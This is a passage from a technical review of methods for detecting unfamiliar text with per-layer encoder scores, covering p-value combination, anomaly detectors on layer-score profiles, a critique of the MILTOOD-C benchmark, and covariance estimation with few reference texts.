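Masked-word training continues the encoder's original pretraining task on the familiar texts, which should draw their vectors closer together. It raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.015. Training against public text adds a temporary classifier and updates the whole encoder to distinguish the familiar texts from an equal number of sentences from Wikipedia and a corpus of books. It raised BERT's AUROC by 0.037 and 0.045, and RoBERTa's by 0.019 on CLINC150, but slightly lowered RoBERTa's nearly perfect score on SST. The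 temporary classifier was a poor detector on its own, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74, so the benefit comes from the changed vectors.

The best version reached 0.844 on CLINC150, far below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues got from a classifier fine-tuned on the intent labels. Where labels exist, fine-tuning on them is likely to help more than summing layers.

### Combining p-values instead of distances

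Standardising with a mean and a standard deviation works best when the scores are roughly normal. A p-value needs no such assumption, because it uses only the rank of the new score among familiar ones. With $N$ held-out familiar texts,

$$p_\ell(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_\ell(x_i)\ge s_\ell(x)\}}{N+1}.$$

In every layer, a p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar texts score at least as high. However, with 1,000 reference texts the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so a text six standard deviations from the mean can get the same p-value as one sixty standard deviations away.

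Flagging a text whenever any layer's p-value falls below 0.05 would cause too many false alarms. With 12 independent layers, the rate would be $1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%$. Statisticians have developed better rules for combining p-values. Two of them are Fisher's statistic and Simes's,

$$F=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell,\qquad p_{\text{Simes}}=\min_{i}\ \frac{L}{i}\,p_{(i)},$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $L$ values. If the layers are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom for familiar text, which turns it into a single combined p-value. The table shows the combined values for two hypothetical texts.

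| P-values in the 12 layers | Fisher | Simes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 in one layer, 0.5 in the others | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 in every layer | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

Simes's rule detects text that stands out in one layer, while Fisher's detects text that is slightly unusual in every layer. But Fisher's small value in the second row is valid only if the layers' p-values are independent. If all 12 layers always give the same p-value, a threshold that should produce 5% false alarms produces about 22%. Computing $F$ for held-out familiar texts and ranking the new text's $F$ among those values restores the intended false-alarm rate, but it adds no evidence beyond what the layers provide.

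Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) use this kind of ranking for the final combined statistic in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*. They tested only image classifiers, on the same 18 combinations as Lee and colleagues. Their best detector uses the maximum of each channel (one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes) instead of Mahalanobis distances. It converts each maximum into a p-value, then combines the p-values within a layer by Simes's rule and across layers by Fisher's. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 96.4% of unfamiliar images on average. Using Simes's rule across layers as well gave 95.3%, and the best version with a single late layer reached only 64.7%.

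Haroush and colleagues infer from Fisher's advantage that signs of abnormality tend to spread through the whole network. The difference of about one point is weak evidence for that, although Fisher's rule also did better in their other pairings. The layer statistics correlated more strongly in DenseNet, which passes each layer's output on to later layers, and Haroush and colleagues suspect that this made Fisher's statistic noisier. With CIFAR-100 as familiar data and SVHN as unfamiliar, their detector caught 83.7% of the unfamiliar images with DenseNet, compared with 89.3% for a competing method. Transformers also carry earlier layers' results forward, so the same concern applies to text.

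Others have tried rules that depend less on independence. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) combines layers with Fisher's statistic or with a harmonic-mean rule, which sums the reciprocals $1/p_\ell$ and is dominated by the smallest p-values. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* fits a normal distribution to each layer's statistic and multiplies the densities. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of that product is $\tfrac12\sum_\ell t_\ell^2$, so unusually low values count as anomalies too. This method did slightly better than Fisher's on every dataset in the paper. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses the same family of rules to combine different detectors rather than layers.

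Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, compared five combination procedures on image classifiers, including some designed for correlated tests. Fisher's method was generally the best, although it assumes the tests are independent. With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour as the score, it lowered average FPR95 (with familiar images as the positive class) over five unfamiliar image sets from 24.09% for the last layer to 7.47%. These results are a good reason to try Fisher's method on text encoders, but neither Li and colleagues nor Haroush and colleagues tested it on them.

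### Plain averages in recent work

Two methods from 2026 dispense with learned weights. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, use a distance to decide how far a model's prediction should move towards a cautious default prediction. Their distance is the plain average of the class-free Mahalanobis distances after $m$ blocks of the network:

$$D(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}D^j(x).$$

The formula does not standardise the distances, so wider blocks contribute more to the sum. Transformer layers all have the same width, but a layer whose distances vary more still dominates the ranking.

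Ziomek and colleagues report that intermediate blocks improve the signal in deeper networks, but they used several blocks only for image models, including all 12 blocks of a vision transformer. For text, they used only the final embeddings of a DistilBERT model trained to predict Amazon review scores and tested on reviews from Google Play, TripAdvisor and Yelp. They therefore did not test averaging over layers on text.

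*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) averages cosine similarities instead. At each chosen layer, the method computes the mean vector of every class, scales it to unit length and keeps the new image's highest similarity to any class mean. The anomaly score is 1 minus the average of these similarities. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which limits the scale problem without removing it. All the tests used convolutional image networks, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as familiar data. Equal weights on the last three stages of the network beat both the last stage alone and weightings that favoured the shallow, middle or deep stage.

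The gains depended on the kind of unfamiliar image. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Gul and colleagues report that the average reached an AUROC of 0.989 on house numbers, compared with 0.936 for the maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, the average reached 0.879 and the softmax score 0.888. Haroush and colleagues also expect shallow layers to be uninformative when unfamiliar images are close to the training data, and giving the final layer more weight improved their results in such cases. Similarly, in fine-tuned text classifiers, extra layers helped far more with background shift than with new topics. The closest test of plain aggregation on text is in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, which compares the mean, median and minimum of the per-layer scores with anomaly detectors fitted to the whole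 layer-score profile.

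## Anomaly detection on the profile of per-layer scores

A weighted sum reduces a text's layer scores to one number and loses the pattern across layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, by Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, keeps that pattern by treating the profile of layer scores as a short vector. An ordinary anomaly detector then compares this vector with the profiles of familiar texts.

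### From a text to a matrix of scores

The method needs a fine-tuned classifier with $L$ layers and $C$ classes, and a score $s$ that measures how far a vector lies from the texts of one class.

1. Compute the text's vector $z_\ell$ at every layer.
2. Score each vector against each class. This gives a matrix with $L$ rows and $C$ columns, $S_{\ell,y}(x)=s(z_\ell;\mathcal D_{\ell,y})$, where $\mathcal D_{\ell,y}$ holds the layer-$\ell$ vectors of the training texts in class $y$.
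3. Compute the same matrix for every training text. These matrices are the reference set.
4. For each class $y$, fit an anomaly detector $A_y$ to column $y$ of the matrices of that class's own texts. Apply it to column $y$ of the new text's matrix.
5. Take the smallest of the $C$ results and flag the text if it exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

The minimum serves the same purpose here as in the per-class Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour cosine score ignores classes, so its matrix has a single column.

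With 12 layers and 77 classes, the matrix has 924 entries, but each detector uses only 12 of them. This makes fitting much easier than it would be on hidden states, because a covariance matrix for 12 scores has 78 distinct entries, while one for a 768-dimensional hidden state has 295,296.

Darrin and colleagues also tried giving the whole matrix to a single detector. This lowered the average AUROC of the isolation forest, their most reliable detector, from 0.92 to 0.83 across their benchmark.

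### A text that is ordinary in every layer

Suppose a model has four layers whose scores are standardised and normally distributed for familiar text, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Text A scores 1.2 in all four layers, while text B scores 1.2 in the two lower layers and −1.2 in the two upper ones. Text B could be a message in an unfamiliar style that the top layers of a fine-tuned classifier map close to a known class.

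About 12% of familiar texts score above 1.2 in any given layer, and the same share score below −1.2, so neither text stands out in any single layer. The table shows the results of combining the layers.

| Way of combining the four scores | Text A | Text B | Familiar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Median | 1.2 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance of the profile | 1.6 | 57.6 | below 9.5 for 95% |
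| IRW depth of the profile | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 on average |

The mean and the median make text B look perfectly typical. The Mahalanobis distance flags it because the difference between two layers' scores has a standard deviation of only 0.45 in familiar text, but is 2.4 in text B. MM++ detects the same kind of inconsistency by concatenating hidden states, but it needs a far larger covariance matrix.

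IRW depth hardly separates the two texts because it gives little weight to narrow directions, such as the contrast between lower and upper layers. The choice of detector in step 4 therefore matters a great deal.

### Detectors that can read a profile

An isolation forest relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest. Each of its trees takes a random sample of familiar profiles, picks a layer at random and a random cut-off between that layer's lowest and highest scores, and divides the sample in two. It repeats this within each part until every profile is alone. A new profile follows the same cuts, and the forest counts how many it takes to reach the end of a branch. The usual score is

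$$A(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts over all trees and $c(n)$ is the number one would expect for a sample of $n$ profiles, about 10.2 for $n=256$. A profile that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores 0.76. Text B would be alone soon after a cut that keeps layer 1 above 1 and another that keeps layer 4 below 0, because hardly any familiar text satisfies both. Darrin and colleagues describe the score as the number of trees needed to isolate a point, but what counts is the number of cuts within a tree.

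The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For a point $x$ with $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$,

$$\text{dens}(x)=\left(\frac1k\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\max\{d_k(x'),\,d(x,x')\}\right)^{-1},\qquad \text{LOF}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{dens}(x')}{\text{dens}(x)} .$$

Here $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two points and $d_k(x')$ is the distance from $x'$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. A LOF well above 1 means the point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. If the familiar scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and $k=2$, a new score of 2.5 has a LOF of 0.83 and one of 7 has a LOF of 2.3.

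The Mahalanobis distance, IRW depth and the cosine score can be used again on profiles instead of hidden states. The cosine score compares only directions, so it would miss a text whose distances are three times their usual size in every layer.

These detectors also differ in how sensitive they are to each layer's scale. Multiplying one layer's scores by 100 doesn't affect an isolation forest, which draws its cuts from that layer's own range, or the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for each layer's scale. The same change would make LOF, IRW depth and the cosine score depend almost entirely on that layer.

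All of them except the cosine score can also flag a text for scoring too low, so they can catch long unfamiliar texts whose mean-pooled vectors lie unusually close to the reference mean. An ordinary distance threshold never catches these texts.

### The MILTOOD-C benchmark

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark called MILTOOD-C to test these combinations. It has 27 datasets: 12 in English, 7 in French, and 4 each in German and Spanish. The texts include film reviews, news, tweets, court judgments, assistant commands and sentence pairs. They fine-tuned a classifier on one dataset and took the unfamiliar text from other datasets in the same language. They left out unfamiliar text in a different language because every method detected it easily.

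The paper gives inconsistent counts of its own experiments:

- **Pairs of datasets.** The introduction mentions over 186 pairs and a later passage mentions 180. The full list in the appendix contains 176, of which 110 are English, 42 French, 12 German and 12 Spanish.
- **Encoders.** The introduction mentions four models, but the description of the experiments names six: BERT in base, large and multilingual versions, DistilBERT, and RoBERTa in base and large versions.
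- **Classes.** The published version advertises tasks with up to 150 classes and the 2023 preprint up to 77, yet both print the same averages. The list of pairs stops at Banking77, with 77 classes. The results for CLINC150, which has 150, are in a separate table.

No detector can solve two of the 176 pairs, because both sides contain the same TREC questions. The questions appear once with coarse labels and once with fine labels, and each version serves as unfamiliar text for the other. An otherwise perfect detector would still have an average AUROC of about 0.994.

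### Results

The table shows average AUROC, followed by average FPR95 with unfamiliar text as the positive class. Each column corresponds to a type of score, which the detector computes at every layer.

| How the layers are combined | Mahalanobis | Nearest-neighbour cosine | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 / 0.25 | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Feature averaging | 0.80 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.64 |
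| Mean of the layer scores | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| Isolation forest on the profile | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.89 / 0.34 |
| LOF on the profile | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the profile | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.50 |
| Cosine score on the profile | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.89 / 0.28 |
| IRW depth on the profile | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.99 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.43 |

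The best combination computes the cosine score at each layer, then the IRW depth of the resulting profile. It reaches 0.99 with a spread of 0.07, compared with 0.92 and 0.11 for the cosine score at the last layer. Its FPR95 averages 0.02 with a spread of 0.15, so it must fail badly on a few pairs and make almost no errors on the rest. As with TRUSTED, the spreads include differences between datasets and encoders.

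With Mahalanobis distances, only the isolation forest improves on the last layer alone, and its gain of 0.02 is small next to spreads of 0.10 and 0.11. Averaging the distances over layers is much worse than using the last layer. Differences in scale between layers probably explain part of this pattern. The two detectors that ignore scale, the isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance applied to the layer scores, combine Mahalanobis distances best. With cosine scores, which all lie between −1 and 1, the scale-sensitive detectors do best. Darrin and colleagues do not test this explanation, but standardising each layer's distances before fitting LOF or IRW depth would be a simple test.

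The isolation forest nearly matches the oracle layer for Mahalanobis distances (0.94 against 0.95) and IRW depth (0.89 against 0.90). For cosine scores, the best combination beats the oracle (0.99 against 0.97). This is possible because the oracle is limited to one layer per test, while the profile uses all of them.

Darrin and colleagues also examined which layers the isolation forest relies on, using SHAP, a technique that divides a model's output among its inputs. For a BERT classifier trained on GoEmotions, a set of short comments labelled by emotion, the most important layers differed between two unfamiliar datasets, and the last layer was not the most important for either. The forest was fitted only on familiar text, so the same detector can rely on different layers for different kinds of unfamiliar text, which a fixed set of layer weights cannot do.

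The gains were larger in the separate test on classifiers with many intents. With cosine scores, using the isolation forest instead of the last layer alone raised AUROC from 0.88 to 1.00 on CLINC150 and from 0.77 to 0.95 on HINT3, another intent dataset. With Mahalanobis distances, it raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90 on CLINC150 but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.68 on HINT3.

### Doubts about the headline numbers

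Darrin and colleagues chose the combination of cosine scores and IRW depth by comparing it with the alternatives on the same benchmark they use to report its performance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain its lead, because the best detector that doesn't aggregate cosine scores is 0.05 behind over many pairs. A greater worry is that the choice may not carry over to a new setting. IRW depth was the worst of the five profile detectors for Mahalanobis distances, and nothing known in advance would have suggested choosing it for cosine scores.

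A variant in the appendix computes IRW depths at each layer and fits one Mahalanobis distance to the whole matrix of layers and classes. Its AUROC is 0.99 on the English pairs, with a spread of 0.02, but only 0.60 on French, 0.57 on Spanish and 0.65 on German. Selecting on English alone would therefore have led to a detector that barely works in the other languages. The cosine-and-IRW combination is missing from the language tables, although the text describes it as stable across languages.

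The last-layer baseline is also doubtful. The appendix gives separate results for 24 of the 25 datasets used as familiar text, and the next table compares the unweighted averages of these results with the headline figures.

| Per-layer score and combination | Headline AUROC | Average over 24 familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.90 |
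| Mahalanobis, feature averaging | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Cosine, last layer | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Cosine, isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Cosine, feature averaging | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The last-layer rows change most, and weighting the datasets by their number of pairs shifts those two figures by at most 0.02. The tables also disagree on English alone. The language table gives 0.92 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance on English, but the nine English datasets with their own results average 0.80, and a perfect score on the missing tenth would raise that only to 0.82. The isolation forest therefore beats the last layer in both sets of tables, by 0.02 in one and about 0.10 in the other.

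Another set of tables groups the results by unfamiliar dataset instead, and nearly every AUROC in them lies between 0.3 and 0.55. Regrouping the same pairs cannot change their overall average from about 0.9 to 0.5, so these tables must contain an error or describe something else.

A more basic problem is that step 3 scores each training text against a reference set that contains the text itself. Under the cosine score, every training text is its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 1 at every layer, so all reference profiles equal $(-1,\dots,-1)$. Any other profile then has an IRW depth of 0, because along every direction all the reference points lie on the same side of it. Familiar and unfamiliar test texts would therefore get the same score, and AUROC would be 0.5 instead of 0.99.

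The code behind the best result must therefore do something the paper leaves out, such as excluding each text from its own search or scoring held-out texts. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention a held-out split. Reusing the fitting texts does less damage to the other scores, but it still makes the reference profiles look more typical than those of new familiar texts. Anyone implementing the method should compute the reference profiles on familiar texts that were not used to fit the layer scores.

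Finally, almost all the pairs join datasets built for different tasks, which makes the test easier, and none uses withheld classes of a dataset as unfamiliar text. An image experiment in the same appendix suggests that the choice of test matters. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR photographs, an isolation forest on Mahalanobis distances beat the last layer on nine of ten unfamiliar image sets, mostly by three to six points of AUROC. On the tenth, CIFAR-10, whose photographs closely resemble the training images, the forest's AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.960 for the last layer. Image results may not transfer to text, but if this weakness does, the forest would be poor at detecting new topics in a familiar style.

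### Why feature averaging did worse here

On MILTOOD-C, feature averaging lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80. Colombo and colleagues also found that averaging hurt performance, while Chen and colleagues found that it helped with their method, Avg-Avg. The TRUSTED detector, which applies IRW depth to averaged vectors, reached 0.970 in Colombo and colleagues' experiments but only 0.74 on MILTOOD-C, although Colombo is an author of both papers.

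The three studies share four familiar datasets, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer, before any averaging.

| Familiar text | Chen and colleagues | Colombo and colleagues | Darrin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.919 | 0.863 | 0.72 |
| IMDB | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.77 |
| TREC | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.93 |

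The MILTOOD-C figures are lower for every dataset, by about 0.2 for the two film-review datasets, so something other than feature averaging must already differ at this stage. On these four datasets, feature averaging with the Mahalanobis distance gives 0.82 on MILTOOD-C and the last layer gives 0.81, so averaging made little difference there.

Several differences between the studies could contribute:

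- **Token pooling.** Most of Avg-Avg's gain depends on averaging the tokens as well as the layers. Darrin and colleagues do not state how they pool tokens, so their feature averages may lack the part that helps most. That cannot account for the low last-layer figures, since Chen and colleagues used the CLS vector there too.
- **Covariance.** Darrin and colleagues estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, as Colombo and colleagues do. CLINC150 has only 100 training texts per class, too few for such a matrix, which may explain why their last-layer Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.77 there, while Podolskiy and colleagues reached 0.984 on out-of-scope queries from the same dataset. It is a poor explanation for SST-2 and IMDB, which have two classes and thousands of texts in each.
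- **Unfamiliar text.** The MILTOOD-C pairs include IMDB as unfamiliar text for SST-2, a background shift on which Chen and colleagues measured 0.699 at the last layer. But one such pair out of eleven can lower an average of 0.92 only to about 0.90. For TREC, removing the unsolvable pair with its own fine-grained version would raise the average from 0.83 to about 0.86.

The MILTOOD-C results are weak evidence against Avg-Avg, which the benchmark did not include. On the four shared datasets, an isolation forest on Mahalanobis profiles averages 0.96, compared with 0.993 for Avg-Avg in Chen and colleagues' tests. The unfamiliar texts differ, so these averages cannot be used to rank the methods, but they give no reason to prefer the more complicated isolation forest on this kind of data.

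### Scores based on the change between layers

A profile describes where a text lies relative to familiar texts at each layer. Some detectors instead measure how the text's vector changes from one layer to the next. A crude way to do this is to replace the profile with the differences between neighbouring layers' scores. If the first layer's score is kept, the Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because the new numbers are an invertible linear function of the profile. An isolation forest could benefit, because it splits on one number at a time and a single split on the difference between layers 2 and 3 would isolate text B.

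BLOOD, by Jelenić and colleagues, uses the network's own transformations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) assigns to each step from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$ a number $\phi_\ell(x)$ that describes how smoothly the network transforms this particular text. A step is smooth if a small change in the incoming vector causes only a small change in the outgoing one. A natural way to measure this is to add up the squared entries of the Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$, which holds the sensitivity of every output coordinate to every input coordinate. That matrix is large, but one can estimate the sum without writing it out, because for independent standard normal vectors $v$ and $w$

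$$\mathbb E\big[(w^\top J_\ell\, v)^2\big]=\sum_{i,j}(J_\ell)_{ij}^2 .$$

Averaging $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$ over several random draws gives an estimate $\hat\phi_\ell(x)$. The true value is $4\times 768=3{,}072$ for a step that doubles every coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector, and 768 for a step that leaves the vector unchanged.

Jelenić and colleagues turn these estimates into a detector in two ways:

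$$\text{BLOOD}_M(x)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\hat\phi_\ell(x),\qquad \text{BLOOD}_L(x)=\hat\phi_{L-1}(x).$$

In their notation, layer $L$ produces the logits, so $\text{BLOOD}_L$ uses only the classifier's final step. They included both versions to see how much the choice of layer matters, and expected the upper layers to work better because lower layers capture general, low-level features.

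BLOOD computes its score from only the network and the text, so it needs no stored vectors, class means or covariance matrices, and it needs familiar text only to set the threshold. However, it cannot detect a text that passes smoothly through the network but ends up far from anything in the training data. $\text{BLOOD}_M$ is also a plain average, so a layer with large values can dominate it, as with unstandardised distances. The $L-1$ estimates form a profile that one could pass to an isolation forest, as with distances, without deciding beforehand whether the upper layers matter most.

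The path of a text's representation through the layers can also serve as a signal for generated text. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) applies this idea to language models that solve mathematical problems. More recent work on text, such as *AP-OOD*, instead refines how tokens are pooled. The two approaches could be combined, because computing a learned token-pooling distance at every layer would produce another per-layer profile.

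## Reference data, covariance estimates and running cost

Every per-layer distance relies on statistics estimated from familiar text, and the number of statistics grows with the number of layers and classes. A separate covariance matrix for each of CLINC150's 150 classes at each of 12 layers makes 1,800 matrices. They contain about 530 million distinct numbers, to be estimated from the dataset's 15,000 training texts.

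### Why reference texts score too low

Suppose a detector fits a mean $\hat\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ to $N$ texts with $d$ numbers per vector, and then scores the same texts. If $\hat\Sigma$ is the usual unbiased estimate, the squared distances always have the same total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\hat\mu)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}(N-1)\hat\Sigma\big)=(N-1)\,d .$$

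The average is therefore $d(N-1)/N$ for any data. For normally distributed vectors, these distances follow a scaled beta distribution (*Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality*, 2019).

A new familiar text from the same normal distribution has a higher average:

$$\mathbb E\big[s_{\text{free}}(z_{\text{new}})\big]=d\cdot\frac{N+1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-1}{N-d-2}.$$

The factor $(N+1)/N$ comes from the error in the estimated mean and is close to 1. The other factor comes from inverting an estimated covariance matrix. Sampling error makes the estimated variance too small in some directions, and the inverse magnifies deviations along those directions. The formula requires $N>d+2$.

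The table shows the result for $d=768$. The last column assumes that the designer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the reference texts, which should give a 5% false alarm rate.

| Reference texts | Average score of reference texts | Average score of new familiar texts | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 767 | 3,339 | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 | about 50% |
| 100,000 | 768 | 774 | about 7% |

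Darrin and colleagues choose their threshold this way, from training texts. For a single-layer detector, their AUROC figures would not show the problem, because familiar and unfamiliar test texts both get inflated scores.

A small reference set also makes detection worse, even with a correct threshold. Suppose an unfamiliar text's shift adds 200 to its squared distance under the true covariance matrix. That increase is 5.1 standard deviations of the familiar scores. With a matrix estimated from 1,000 texts, the same shift raises the score by only about 2.4 standard deviations, because the familiar scores vary much more.

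Reusing the reference texts harms a detector more if it uses the whole layer-score profile. With 1,000 reference texts, their scores cluster around 767 in every layer, with a standard deviation of about 19, while new texts score around 3,339 or more. Practically every new text, familiar or not, would lie above all the cuts of an isolation forest, so AUROC would be 0.5. Nearest-neighbour profiles fail in the same way at any sample size unless the search excludes self-matches.

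### Getting honest scores for familiar text

Thresholds and aggregators therefore need scores of familiar texts that the detector was not fitted on. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* splits the data in two, fits the layer means and covariances on one part, and trains the aggregator on the other part's scores. It then refits the means and covariances on all the data. The same split works for a detector of unfamiliar text.

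When data are scarce, the final refit can make the existing threshold far too high. With 2,000 texts in total, new familiar texts have an average score of 3,339 under the covariance from half the data and about 1,249 under the covariance from all of it. With a threshold chosen before the refit, the detector would then miss most unfamiliar text. It is safer to keep the original fit or to choose the threshold again on fresh familiar texts.

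For the class-free Mahalanobis distance, holding out data is unnecessary. If $D_i$ is the distance of reference text $i$ under the full fit, its distance under a fit without that text is

$$D_i^{\text{out}}=\frac{N^2(N-2)\,D_i}{(N-1)\big[(N-1)^2-N D_i\big]} .$$

With $N=1{,}000$, the formula raises a score of 767 to about 3,320, close to what a new text would get. One can apply it at every layer and fit the aggregator to the corrected profiles. The formula is exact only for the plain covariance estimate. For other detectors, one can split the reference set into ten parts and score each part with a detector fitted on the other nine. A nearest-neighbour search only has to skip the text itself and any duplicates.

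### Covariance estimates from few texts

A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ texts has rank at most $N-1$, so in 768 dimensions it has no inverse unless there are more than 768 texts. Software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions in which the reference texts do not vary. With 60 texts, it ignores at least 709 of the 768 directions. In a fine-tuned classifier, these are likely to include many of the low-variance directions in which unfamiliar text stands out.

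When Podolskiy and colleagues fitted the distance on smaller shares of CLINC150's training set, performance dropped least for the class-free version. The partial variants, which leave the highest-variance directions out of the sum, were also more stable than the standard per-class distance. The class-free version may have been the most stable because it has no class means to estimate. With 10% of the data, each of the 150 class means would be estimated from ten texts, and the error in that mean would add about 10% to the distances of new texts, whereas a single mean would be estimated from 1,500 texts.

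In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 60 texts from ROSTD, a set of assistant queries, using five examples for each of its 12 intents. With a covariance matrix estimated from the same 60 texts, AUROC was 0.850. Estimating the matrix from the full training set of about 30,000 texts, with the same classifier, raised AUROC to 0.989, close to the 0.998 of a classifier trained on the full set. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the covariance estimate rather than from the vectors. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 texts, too few for the matrix to have an inverse, so covering more directions evidently helps well before all of them are covered.

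The usual repair is shrinkage, which MM++ also applies to its joined layers:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I .$$

Every direction then has some variance, so the inverse exists. The Ledoit-Wolf method calculates the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix. A cruder fix keeps each coordinate's variance and sets all covariances to zero. The table shows AUROC with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs. Shrinkage uses $\alpha=0.1$.

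| Familiar text | Reference texts | Plain estimate | Variances only | Shrinkage | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage scored within 0.001 of shrinkage with a fixed $\alpha$ on every dataset. Talur and colleagues recommend shrinkage, but on the three smaller reference sets, the results from the repaired covariance estimates differed from one another far less than they varied between runs. On CLINC150, the repairs improved results by at most 0.005, and two scores that need no covariance matrix did just as well. With ten examples per intent on that dataset, the plain estimate and shrinkage both reached about 0.96.

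Shrinkage also weakens the signal in low-variance directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, $\alpha=0.1$ changes them to 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distance of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 9.1, while that of (2, 0) stays near 1. If familiar and unfamiliar text differ in the high-variance directions instead, shrinkage helps little. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which uses Ledoit-Wolf in its own detector, also suggests that shrinkage has limited benefit in that case.

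When a detector joins several layers, shrinkage can almost remove the influence of a layer with small variance. If one layer's coordinates have a variance of 100 and another's a variance of 1, shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ raises the smaller variance to about 6. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for images, avoids this by standardising every coordinate before it applies Ledoit-Wolf and adds a small constant to the diagonal. The same order of steps makes sense for joined text layers.

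### Sharing a matrix or reducing the dimension

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes often helps more than shrinkage. TREC-10 has 4,907 training texts in six classes, or about 818 per class. If the vectors were normal, new texts from a class of that size would have an average score of about 13,100 with a separate matrix and about 912 with a shared one, compared with 768 if the true covariance were known. Sharing a matrix assumes that all classes have the same covariance. If one class varies far more than the others, its ordinary texts will get high scores even with more training data.

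Another option is to reduce the dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. With 1,000 reference texts and 100 retained directions, the squared distance of new familiar texts averages 111, compared with 100 if the true covariance were known. In the full space, the average is 3,339 instead of 768. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes a detector that combines PCA with a robust covariance estimate for each class. This estimate uses the most compact subset of the reference texts, so a few odd texts cannot inflate it. However, PCA discards the narrow directions, including those beyond the 150th, where Podolskiy and colleagues found the clearest signal on CLINC150. It suits untuned encoders and small reference sets better than well-trained classifiers with plenty of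 data.

For normally distributed data, scores on new texts are roughly $N/(N-d)$ times those on reference texts, where $N$ is the number of texts used to estimate each covariance matrix and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten times as many texts as dimensions, new scores are about 11% higher, and the plain estimate is good enough if the threshold comes from held-out texts. With only twice as many, new scores are about double, and shrinkage is worth testing. Below $d+2$ texts, shrinkage, a diagonal matrix or fewer dimensions is necessary. Separate class matrices reach these limits much sooner than a shared one because each is estimated from fewer texts.

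### Storage

The table assumes 4 bytes per number. The first five rows are for an encoder with 768 numbers per vector, and the last two for a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

| What the detector stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One shared covariance matrix | 2.4 MB |
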